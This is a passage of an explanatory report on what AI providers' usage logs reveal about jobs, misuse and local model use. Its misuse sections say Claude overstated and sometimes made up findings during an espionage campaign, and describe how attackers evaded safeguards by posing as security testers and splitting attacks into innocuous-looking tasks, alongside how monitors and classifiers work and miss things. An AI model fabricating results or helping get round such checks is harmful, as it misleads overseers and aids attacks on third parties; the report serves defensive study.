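The companies agree more closely on the link between AI use and national wealth. A country with 1% higher income per person has about 0.7% more Claude use per person in Anthropic's data, and 0.9% more AI use in Google's. This finding is more credible than most because two companies with different customers and methods reached it.

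### How observed exposure works

Governments and economists want to know which jobs AI will affect. Early measures relied on judgments about what AI could do. Eloundou and colleagues gave each O*NET task a score of 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would require additional software, and 0 otherwise. Many tasks that a model could speed up in theory never appear in usage logs. For example, authorising drug refills scores 1, but Anthropic has never observed Claude doing it.

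In 2026, Anthropic combined these scores with its own usage data in a measure called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if AI could speed it up in theory and it appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic. Automated use has full weight and augmented use has half. An occupation's exposure is then the weighted total of its covered tasks. In simplified form,

$$\text{exposure} = \sum_t w_t\, c_t\, m_t,$$

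where $w_t$ is the share of working time that task $t$ takes up, $c_t$ is 1 if the task is covered and 0 if it isn't, and $m_t$ is 1 for automated use and ½ for augmented use. Suppose bookkeepers spend 40% of their time entering invoices, which Claude's users automate, and 20% writing letters, which they write together with Claude. If nothing else is covered, bookkeepers' exposure is 0.4 + 0.2 × ½, or 50%.

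Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry workers scored 67%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks and bartenders, scored zero. Computer and mathematical occupations as a group had a theoretical exposure of 94% and an observed exposure of 33%.

Anthropic then compared observed exposure with labour statistics. For every additional ten percentage points of exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 0.6 points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034. The theoretical scores alone did not correlate with projected growth. But these projections are forecasts, so the correlation with observed exposure doesn't show that anyone has lost a job to AI.

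Unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI hadn't risen measurably since late 2022 compared with that of workers with no exposure. The method could have detected a difference of roughly one percentage point. People aged 22 to 25 may have been affected, as their rate of starting new jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant. Using payroll records, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had found a 6% to 16% fall in employment for the same age group in exposed occupations, which they attributed mainly to slower hiring.

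### Do the scores describe jobs or customers?

*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) argues that exposure scores based on usage logs mix how useful AI is in an occupation with how many people from that occupation a company's product attracts. Computer and mathematical occupations generate 32% of consumer Claude conversations but account for 3.4% of US employment, so Claude's data over-represent them about ninefold. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but generate 0.7% of conversations.

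Their model of the measured score for occupation $o$ on platform $p$ is

$$E_{o,p} = \psi_{o,p} E_o + \eta_{o,p} + u_{o,p}.$$

Here $E_o$ is the true exposure, and $\psi_{o,p}$ is the occupation's share of conversations divided by its share of employment. The term $\eta_{o,p}$ covers differences between the tasks people do at work and those they bring to the platform, and $u_{o,p}$ is random noise. A larger sample reduces the noise but not the other distortions, because the additional conversations come from the same customers.

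Yin and Ogut built ten versions of an exposure score to test how much this matters. All ten used the same ratings of what AI can do and differed only in their conversation shares, some of which came from Claude's consumer or enterprise traffic at various dates and others from Microsoft Copilot. They then used the same US census survey data from 2015 to 2024 to estimate how each score related to employment after 2022.

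The largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. With the first release of consumer Claude data, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a 0.12 percentage point fall in employment. With the latest release, the fall was 0.22 points, using the same employment data. Replacing the consumer data with enterprise Claude data reversed the sign of the association.

Yin and Ogut then divided each score by $\psi_{o,p}$ to match the make-up of the workforce. With Claude data, the estimated effect on employment shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. With Copilot data, which match the workforce more closely, it shrank by 42% and remained statistically significant. The link between Anthropic's score and the Bureau's growth projections also weakened, from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points per standard deviation.

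The test may exaggerate the problem for observed exposure itself. Yin and Ogut weight the ratings by each occupation's share of conversations, so programmers' scores rise with every additional chat about code. In Anthropic's description, a task only has to pass a minimum amount of use, and further conversations don't raise its coverage. But the minimum still favours occupations with many Claude users. Yin and Ogut's correction adjusts for which occupations appear in the logs but not for which tasks people in those occupations bring to Claude, because no representative data on that exist.

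Even so, their criticism of how people use the scores is convincing. The logs can show where workers use AI to help them, but they are a poor guide to where AI is replacing people, because a clerk who has lost a job to AI no longer asks Claude for help with it. Yin and Ogut found that if a hypothetical $10 billion retraining programme were allocated using a ranking based on platform data, 39% of the money would go to occupations that a workforce-weighted ranking doesn't identify as exposed.

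### Can anyone outside check the figures?

The companies choose how to measure usage and what to publish. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) objects that recent reports from Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention erotic content. Anthropic's June edition does say that personal creative writing on Claude is mostly fan fiction, world-building and poetry, but those categories don't show how much of it is erotic.

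Repeating a company's analysis on other data is difficult. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that its authors couldn't release, so they repeated the work on WildChat, the public collection of chats. Copilot recognises returning users by their logins and cookies, but WildChat has only scrambled network addresses, which identify them much less reliably. The authors also had to drop all chats from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the automated requests in the collection.

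The AI Observatory is an attempt to build an independent source of data on how people use AI. Anka Reuel, a Stanford computer scientist who co-leads the project, says in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that nothing independent exists to corroborate the companies' reports. The project combines seven earlier datasets of real conversations whose users agreed to share them. They contain 24,521 conversations and 85,633 turns, where a turn is a prompt and its answer. About 5,000 people held these conversations between 2023 and 2025 with 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Shayne Longpre, who led the research with Reuel, argues that no single company's report gives the full picture. According to Guo, the company reports tended to miss differences between a company's own models.

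The Observatory's data cover many companies' models, so they can reveal differences that no single provider could find, but they average fewer than 500 conversations per model. The users had agreed to take part in earlier studies, and the data end before much of the recent growth in agents. The Observatory can show that people use AI for something the companies don't report, but it can't be used to check whether Anthropic's figure of 46% for work should be 40%.

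Observed exposure also leaves out personal use and coursework, which by Anthropic's count made up 54% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. In Google's data, non-work use was 86% of conversations. Leaving out these conversations is reasonable in a study of jobs, but it means the measure doesn't show what people do with AI in general.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is a much larger independent source on ChatGPT. From July 2025 to June 2026, 73,852 people in the United States shared their conversations. The researchers analysed 3.4 million of them and found that health was the most common subject, at one in ten, ahead of work. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure of 30% for work, because Rutgers classifies each conversation by its main subject and OpenAI by whether it served a job. A nurse's question about a drug could count as health in one study and work in the other.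 Health questions peak around 5 and 6 a.m. in the Rutgers data, which matches Anthropic's finding that Claude's users ask for sleep advice around 5 a.m. The participants were volunteers, who may behave differently from people who would never share their chats.

Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers came closest to an independent check of a company's own logs. The contracts let the researchers publish results inconvenient for Anthropic, which could review them only for privacy, misuse risks, confidential information and accuracy. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. But the researchers couldn't check Claude's labels against the conversations.

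### How good is the baseline?

Providers' usage logs are a poor record of the whole economy. A government couldn't learn from any provider's figures what share of bookkeepers use AI, because each company knows only its own customers. Most published samples also leave out the business accounts where much of the work probably happens. Local use makes these existing gaps larger.

Usage logs show which tasks people bring to a particular product in far more detail than surveys or official statistics, and they pick up changes within days, so losing these records would matter most here. Interpreting a change often requires a second log. When programmers left Claude.ai, Anthropic could see coding grow in its API traffic and explain part of the fall from 24% to 19%. If they had moved to models on their own computers instead, the Claude.ai figures could have looked much the same, and Anthropic would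 have had to guess where the coding had gone.

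## What have usage logs shown about misuse and new capabilities?

Economists can study usage logs without knowing who Petra Holm is, and the methods described so far try to keep them from finding out. Investigators who look for misuse need to know who is behind an account, what else it has been used for, and which other accounts belong to the same people. They publish only cases that they found and chose to describe, so readers can learn a lot from them about how an attack works, but the cases are a poor guide to how common attacks are.

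### How an account comes to be investigated

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get leads from automated detection tools, the staff who enforce its rules, partners who share intelligence, and public sources. The automated tools are usually classifiers that check one exchange at a time, so they have trouble detecting misuse that is only visible across many exchanges. For example, a request to click a button on a web page could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

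*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes how Anthropic monitors for harmful use. A model summarizes each exchange in a few hundred tokens, including what the user seemed to want and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the potential harm and cites the exchanges that support the rating.

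If the report looks serious, a human reviewer reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of the user's other exchanges, which helps catch reports based on unrepresentative examples. If the reviewer confirms a violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user. Staff who compared summaries with the original exchanges found 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm.

Some misuse is visible only when conversations from different accounts are compared. Clio once clustered conversations from many accounts in which users asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found coordinated abuse and removed the accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic takes no automatic action against users based on a cluster alone.

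In bigger cases, investigators also try to work out who is responsible. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a group of users who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy. They wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China and mostly worked during mainland business hours, so OpenAI concluded that they were probably based on the mainland. Investigators often continue the search outside the log. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts and led to a supposed research institute with a website full of copied academic work.

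The company then bans the accounts, uses what it learned to improve its classifiers, and may share its findings with governments and other firms.

### An attack that AI mostly ran

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it believes worked for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided the attack into small tasks, each of which looked legitimate alone. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and alerting authorities and some of the targets.

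Claude ran on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could see the requests and estimated from their volume and timing that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At the peak, several requests arrived every second, far faster than a person could type. Much more data went into Claude than text came out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. The victims' own records might have revealed the break-ins, but probably not how little the human operators did.

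The log was less reliable on whether the attacks worked, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. Anthropic could confirm only a handful of successful intrusions.

Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention. It had predicted that AI would become more capable of such attacks, and was surprised mainly by how fast it happened. The logs were therefore the first warning that attackers were already using AI this way, although people knew beforehand that they might.

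### What 832 banned accounts had in common

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, looked for trends among 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than that over the year, and the researchers picked the ones whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify.

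They summarised what each account had done and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of cyberattack methods. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are goals such as avoiding detection or stealing data. They recorded 13,873 observations across the 832 accounts, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three components: how threatening the person behind the account appears, how much the model contributed, and how much harm followed or could have followed. Security analysts usually multiply such components. Guru and colleagues added them because multiplying would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware with Claude but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

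Most of the accounts used Claude for preparation, including 69% that used it to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a network they had already broken into. These 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. An attacker's technical skill and the number of techniques used were both only weakly related to the rest of the score.

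The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

### How much of the rise could better detection explain?

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this rise, but they don't estimate how much. If Anthropic had improved equally at catching every kind of attacker, it would have banned more accounts without changing the share with higher scores. Better detection could raise that share only if it improved more for risky accounts than for low-risk ones.

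The study included about 0.50 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half of the year and 1.28 in the second. If the real mix of attackers hadn't changed, Anthropic's chance of finding and documenting a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to grow by a factor of about 2.5 to produce these figures.

A rise of 22.6 percentage points is large for six months, but Anthropic was working on this kind of detection at the time. It discovered the espionage campaign around the start of the second half, and responded by improving its cyber classifiers and developing ways to spot autonomous attacks early. The risk scores also draw on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a better classifier could raise an account's score as well as its chance of being caught. Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise, though it probably explains only part of it.

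More detailed recording of each account in the second half looks like a weak explanation, because it should have raised the number of techniques per account, and the median was 16 in both halves. Guru and colleagues point to a change in what attackers asked for. Searches for user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12%. These changes fit a real move towards live attacks, but the data come from the same selected accounts, and classifiers that had become better at spotting live attacks would produce the same pattern.

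Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but they can't establish it from a rising share within a hand-picked group.

The study also shows that a fixed list of categories can miss important behaviour. The espionage group got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Its operation was unusual because Claude linked the steps together and decided what to do next, and the catalogue has no entry for that. Investigators had to look at how the whole operation fitted together to see why it mattered.

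### From one state-backed group to many kinds of attacker

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. By then, the espionage group's way of working had spread to every type of attacker that Anthropic investigated, including criminals after money, political activists and people working alone. In most operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while humans chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen. The espionage group had built its own software to direct Claude, but programs that anyone can download now do much of the same work.

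Anthropic describes these cases as its most notable and novel, and says they aren't typical. A few well-documented examples are good evidence that a lone attacker can now run this sort of operation, but they don't show how many people do it or what share of attacks it accounts for.

The cases also show that a log can be wrong about who is using a model. Companies identify API customers by a key, a secret code that works like a password. Attackers have stolen keys and used them to run their operations, so the activity appears to come from the keys' owners. One political activist did this for a month. In another scheme, criminals sold what they claimed was cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the buyers' requests to a different model, so Anthropic's logs wouldn't contain those conversations.

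In these cases, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except for one attempt at distillation (training another model on their answers to copy their abilities). Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may explain the lack of other cases, but finding no misuse is weaker evidence than finding some. Similarly, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio can't prove that any kind of behaviour is absent.

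### Each company sees a fragment

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back for help with the report.

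The same user's other reports described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. They also said the teams ran open-weight models locally, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI searched social networks and found posts that matched some of the claims, including a rare hashtag, but it couldn't confirm the claim about local models. Its evidence was what one user had typed into ChatGPT, and that user may have wanted to impress a superior.

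OpenAI concluded from this case that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. The conclusion is plausible but rests on little direct evidence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and create images about American technology policy. OpenAI linked one group to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. None of those accounts seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so another company's model or people may have written the posts. OpenAI also couldn't say why the two groups had used American models when Chinese ones were available.

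A company may see only the administrative side of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian group behind a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see it create campaign material.

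Companies can combine some of these fragments by sharing what they find, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they do. Sharing helps when an attacker moves from ChatGPT to Claude, but not when the attacker switches to a model running on a laptop, because no second company has records to share.

### Did logs give the first warning of new capabilities?

Developers test their models before release, but they can only test for what they think of. When Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so, to find uses that nobody had anticipated. The results helped Anthropic improve its safeguards and act against some accounts, but Tamkin and colleagues don't name any specific use that was unexpected.

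Sumers and colleagues report that a monitor flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which weren't on Anthropic's list of harms to look for. It found them by summarising users' activity, not by clustering it. This was an early warning of that use, but it didn't reveal a new capability, since Anthropic already knew that Claude could operate websites. Apart from the work of known testers, the worst behaviour the monitoring had found was some advertising spam on online marketplaces.

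Logs have also shown how long models work without human help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns, from when it started work to when it finished, had a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled and the new users had different projects.

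Before these figures came out, METR had estimated from its tests that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is based on how long a person would need and Anthropic's on how long Claude ran. Still, Anthropic concluded that models could handle more independence than people were giving them. The longest turns also grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Users may have come to trust Claude with more ambitious work.

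The logs showed how people supervise an agent, which METR's tests couldn't measure because no one interacts with the model during them. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every step in advance to intervening when something went wrong.

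Anthropic knew less about agents that other companies had built on its API. Since API requests aren't linked into sessions, it examined nearly a million actions individually and often couldn't tell a real action from a test. For example, it didn't know whether the financial trades Claude ordered were carried out, and it suspected that many apparent data thefts were security exercises. Even when a log shows a model attempting something dangerous, it may not show whether anyone was at risk.

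People have also begun to delegate larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined how people use OpenAI's agent Codex. It found a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) puts that share at 25.6% by May. However, fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

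METR was already measuring the length of tasks that models could complete, so the logs weren't the first warning here either, but they did show how quickly people were starting to hand over such tasks. The numbers are rough, because a language model estimated the task lengths from a sample of 0.1% of users, and Virtualization Review (2026) points out that the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their queries. A request for a day's work also doesn't prove that Codex finished it.

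In all of these examples, the logs were more useful for learning what people did with a capability than for discovering that it existed. This still helps people plan defences, because a capability attackers have begun to use is more urgent than one that exists only in a test.

### Accounts that nobody caught

A count of banned accounts leaves out everyone who avoided detection, and the provider doesn't know how many there are. But it can find some of what its detection misses. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning a sample of conversations was, then compared its ratings with the output of Anthropic's usual classifiers. In one cluster of role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, and Dungeons & Dragons players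 discussing how well their monsters fought.

This kind of check works only on conversations the company holds. Anthropic left some trusted customers with zero-retention agreements out of its safety investigations. People who never opened an account, or who left after a refusal or a ban, aren't in the data. If a repeat of the 832-account study found fewer high-risk accounts, Anthropic couldn't tell from its logs whether attackers had given up, learned to hide better or switched to models on their own machines.

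Rare misuse may be especially hard to find, even in stored conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse, however serious the consequences, because it identifies patterns that many conversations share.

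## How much AI use already takes place out of providers' sight?

Nobody has a direct count of local inference. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, can count downloads but can't see what people do with a model afterwards. Routing services count the requests they pass on to hosting companies, none of which are local. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) calls complete measurement of open-model use "nearly impossible" because some of it is local. Lambert, who runs a public dashboard of open-model adoption measures, describes all of them as "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

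Most published figures for open-weight models cover only models on hosting companies' servers, or combine hosted and local use, but they are easily mistaken for figures on local use alone.

### What download counts include

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, analysed the company's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). One machine can fetch the same file hundreds of times, so they counted at most one download per user per day. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. This left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

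Even then, old models looked implausibly popular. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a program for running models on servers, download OPT-125M, a small model that few people use. For their rankings, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. They consider cleaned-up download counts by far the most reliable measure of how widely people adopt open models. They may be right, but the measure covers much more than chatbots. Before late 2022, about three quarters of downloads were of models that classify or compare text and images.

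One download figure does suggest local use. LM Studio is a program for running language models on a personal computer, and the account lmstudio-community supplies model files for it. Among models created in the year to August 2025, this account had 16.4% of downloads, the largest share of any account, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. Most people who download these files probably want to run a model on their own machine.

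Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models, excluding image generators and classifiers, and found 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. (Elsewhere they give a total of over 3 billion for the models they track.) They count every request for a model file, including repeated requests from automated software, so their total isn't comparable with the one from Longpre and colleagues.

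Part of the sixfold rise may come from a change in method. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal daily spikes from the data up to July 2025 but added later months unfiltered, so a burst of automated downloads would count only in the later figures.

About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Many laptops can run models of this size. But Lambert and Brand warn that automatic processes inflate the counts for small models in particular, so the figures don't show that most downloaded models end up on laptops, and they are least reliable where local use is most likely.

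Other errors make the counts too low. A company can download a model once and run it for thousands of employees. Cloud services also keep their own copies, and some people get their models from other sites, such as ModelScope.

Lambert and Brand reply that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. But their usage data come from OpenRouter, which handles only hosted use. The correlation is a reason to trust downloads as a guide to which models are popular, but we can't use it to work out how many of them run on laptops.

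### What a million downloads could mean

A download count reveals little about how much a model is used. Suppose a small model gets a million downloads in ten weeks, or 50 working days.

In one scenario, 4,000 programmers each run automated tests that download the model five times every working day. Over 50 working days, this produces one million downloads, although nobody has asked the model a real question. Counting only one download per user per day would reduce the total to 200,000, which is still 50 times the number of users.

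In another scenario, a million people each download the model once. Of these, 900,000 try it twice and delete it, and the other 100,000 use it three times a day for a year. Together they have about 111 million sessions, nearly all from the 100,000 who kept the model. Hugging Face's public count and the stricter one would both be the same if none of the million people had ever opened the model.

A single download can also account for more use than all the others combined. If an app maker downloads the model once and builds it into a phone app with five million users, the download count rises by one.

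### Open-weight models on routing services

Routing services measure actual use, but only of models running on servers. OpenRouter, the best known, lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through one connection. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined its records of more than 100 trillion tokens. The team came from OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, and saw only metadata, such as the model, the time and the number of tokens, not any text. Open-weight models' share of tokens had grown to about a third by late 2025.

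Nagle and Yue also used OpenRouter data and found that closed models accounted for 80% of tokens on average, even though open models cost about 84% less. The two results are compatible because their figure is an average over a period when the open-weight share was rising.

Open-weight models then gained ground quickly in 2026. The investor Tomasz Tunguz published a later figure for OpenRouter that covers only traffic from models named in the data. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) and Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) report AI Gateway's figures.

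| Service | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Late 2025 | About a third | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| OpenRouter | June 2026 | 69% | Tunguz |
| Vercel AI Gateway | April 2026 | 11% | Constellation Research |
| Vercel AI Gateway | June 2026 | 29% | Constellation Research |
| Vercel AI Gateway | August 2026 | 56% | Kitson |

The two services' shares differed by 40 percentage points in June, so neither can represent the whole market. Longpre and colleagues had considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it because they found its range of models and users too limited and its figures skewed towards models that are hard to get elsewhere.

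OpenRouter has also grown so much that its shares from 2025 and 2026 describe different groups of customers. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that it handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 2026, up from 7.18 trillion in the same week a year earlier. One DeepSeek model accounted for 65 trillion of the 2026 total. Because traffic is 29 times higher, much of the change in shares probably comes from new customers and new kinds of work rather than from existing customers switching models.

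Token volume is also an imperfect measure of AI use. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* warns that it doesn't measure requests, users or spending, and that some models use more tokens than others for the same work. Two of the ten busiest entries in early September 2026 were free versions of open-weight models, which people may use for jobs they wouldn't pay for. But request counts show a similar shift. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter on August 3, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

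OpenRouter also handles only a small part of hosted use, which Nagle and Yue estimate at just under 1% of the market for language-model inference in 2025. Lambert reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, now processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised versions alone. OpenRouter's entire traffic averaged 30 trillion tokens a day in late November. Amazon and Microsoft probably host a great deal as well, but Lambert hasn't seen them publish separate figures for open-weight models.

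None of this use is local, and many of the models would be hard to run locally. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of the two free models in September's top ten, has 550 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop. If a programmer moves work from a small model on a laptop to a free large one on OpenRouter, the open-weight share goes up while local use goes down.

### Are small models disappearing or just out of sight?

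Aubakirova and colleagues also found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share on OpenRouter. The AI company Mozilla.ai objected to this finding in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*. Developers design such models to run on ordinary computers, so people who want one have little need for a paid server. Mozilla.ai thinks small models are very probably widely used for jobs like translation and summarising, often in private settings.

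The objection is right that OpenRouter's data leave out models run on people's own machines. Small models' falling share on OpenRouter could mean that people had lost interest in them or had moved them to their own machines. But Mozilla.ai gives no figures showing which happened. It also has a commercial interest in the question, since the same article promotes its software for tracking AI use, including on laptops. The download figures fit its account, but automatic downloads could produce much the same pattern.

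### What website visits can show

The OECD paper *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates use by counting unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites, using data from the analytics company Similarweb. Across 37 countries, the average share of the population visiting at least one of them in a month rose from 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. In Singapore, it rose from 36% to 63%.

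The estimate leaves out phone apps, API use, AI features inside other software, and all local use. If Petra wrote all her letters with a model on her own computer and visited ChatGPT once a month with a harder question, she would still count as a user that month. If she stopped visiting, she would appear to have stopped using AI.

These data show no sign, up to early 2026, that local models are drawing large numbers of people away from chatbots. The number of visitors grew, and the average visit lengthened from about 4.5 minutes in mid-2024 to more than 5.5. Businesses could still have moved work from APIs to their own machines without affecting either figure.

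### Programs, browsers and phones

The makers of local AI software have figures that are closer to a count of users. Ollama is a free program that downloads an open-weight model and runs it with a single command. According to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*, the company behind it said in July 2026 that 8.9 million developers used the program each month, twice as many as in January. The company also reported close to a million installations a week.

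These two figures show that installation counts can be misleading. A million installations a week would add up to about 26 million in half a year, but the number of monthly users grew by only about 4.5 million. Although the weekly rate was probably lower earlier in the year, many installations must be repeats or belong to people who soon stop using the program.

The monthly figure also includes people who use models on Ollama's own servers, a service for those whose computers can't handle them. The Next Web doesn't report how many of the 8.9 million use only this service. Ollama announced the number while raising money, so it had good reason to choose a flattering one.

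Models built into other software reach far more devices. Google says in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* that its software for running models locally reaches hundreds of millions of devices. In Chrome, this software runs a small model called Gemini Nano. PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason* reported in 2026 that the browser was installing the model even for people who didn't use AI. Google replied that users can remove it in the settings.

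Chrome has more than 3.4 billion users, but only some of them have the model. According to Android Authority, Chrome downloads it only if a computer has about 20 gigabytes of free space, an unmetered internet connection and sufficient performance. Mike Buckbee checked the 836 users of one website in January 2026. About 41% met the basic requirements for browser, device and language, and roughly a quarter had the model ready to use. With such a small sample from one site, the share for Chrome as a whole could be quite different.

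A person may have a working language model on their computer, and even benefit from it, without ever having typed a prompt. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* explains that Gemini Nano powers a feature that detects scams. While this feature is active, a website that checks whether the model is available can sometimes trigger its download. Whether this counts as AI use depends on what we want to know. It matters for a study of how software protects people from fraud, but a labour economist can ignore it.

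Some local use on phones is deliberate. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. A provider's log could not include these requests, because the farmers could not send them to a server.

### Why people run models themselves

Counts of files and users don't show what people do locally. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running open models, to learn why people run models locally. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and closely read 134 of the most discussed.

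Some forum members wanted control over their tools. One complained that a provider had changed its model without notice and broken a workflow. A model on a user's own disk stays the same until the user replaces it. Others cared about privacy, including one who used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information on the premises.

Cost could favor either local or hosted models. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home used $20 of electricity, while the cheapest provider would have charged $400. Another worked out that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years to save enough on OpenAI's fees to cover its price. The first calculation leaves out the price of the machine, so local inference seems to save money mainly for people who already own suitable hardware and have a lot of text to process.

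Many members also objected to providers' restrictions. They preferred models that other users had altered to refuse less, and used them for horror stories, erotic role-play and other writing. People with criminal aims have their own reasons to avoid a provider, but Lee and colleagues didn't study them.

The forum also shows why most people don't run models on their own computers. Members complained about confusing installation and weaker models, especially in languages other than English. Programs like Ollama have since made installation easier, and open models have improved a great deal. By September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the best closed one on a widely used index of model performance. The best model that fits on a single graphics processor was still 23 points behind, so people who run models locally often give up a good deal of quality.

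Members of an enthusiast forum aren't typical of everyone who runs a model locally, and Lee and colleagues can't say how common each reason is. But if privacy, large volumes of text and forbidden subjects lead people to local models, the conversations missing from providers' logs will differ from the ones still there. This creates selection bias, which a provider couldn't correct by scaling up its figures, even if it knew exactly how many people had left.

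### How large is local use, and is it growing?

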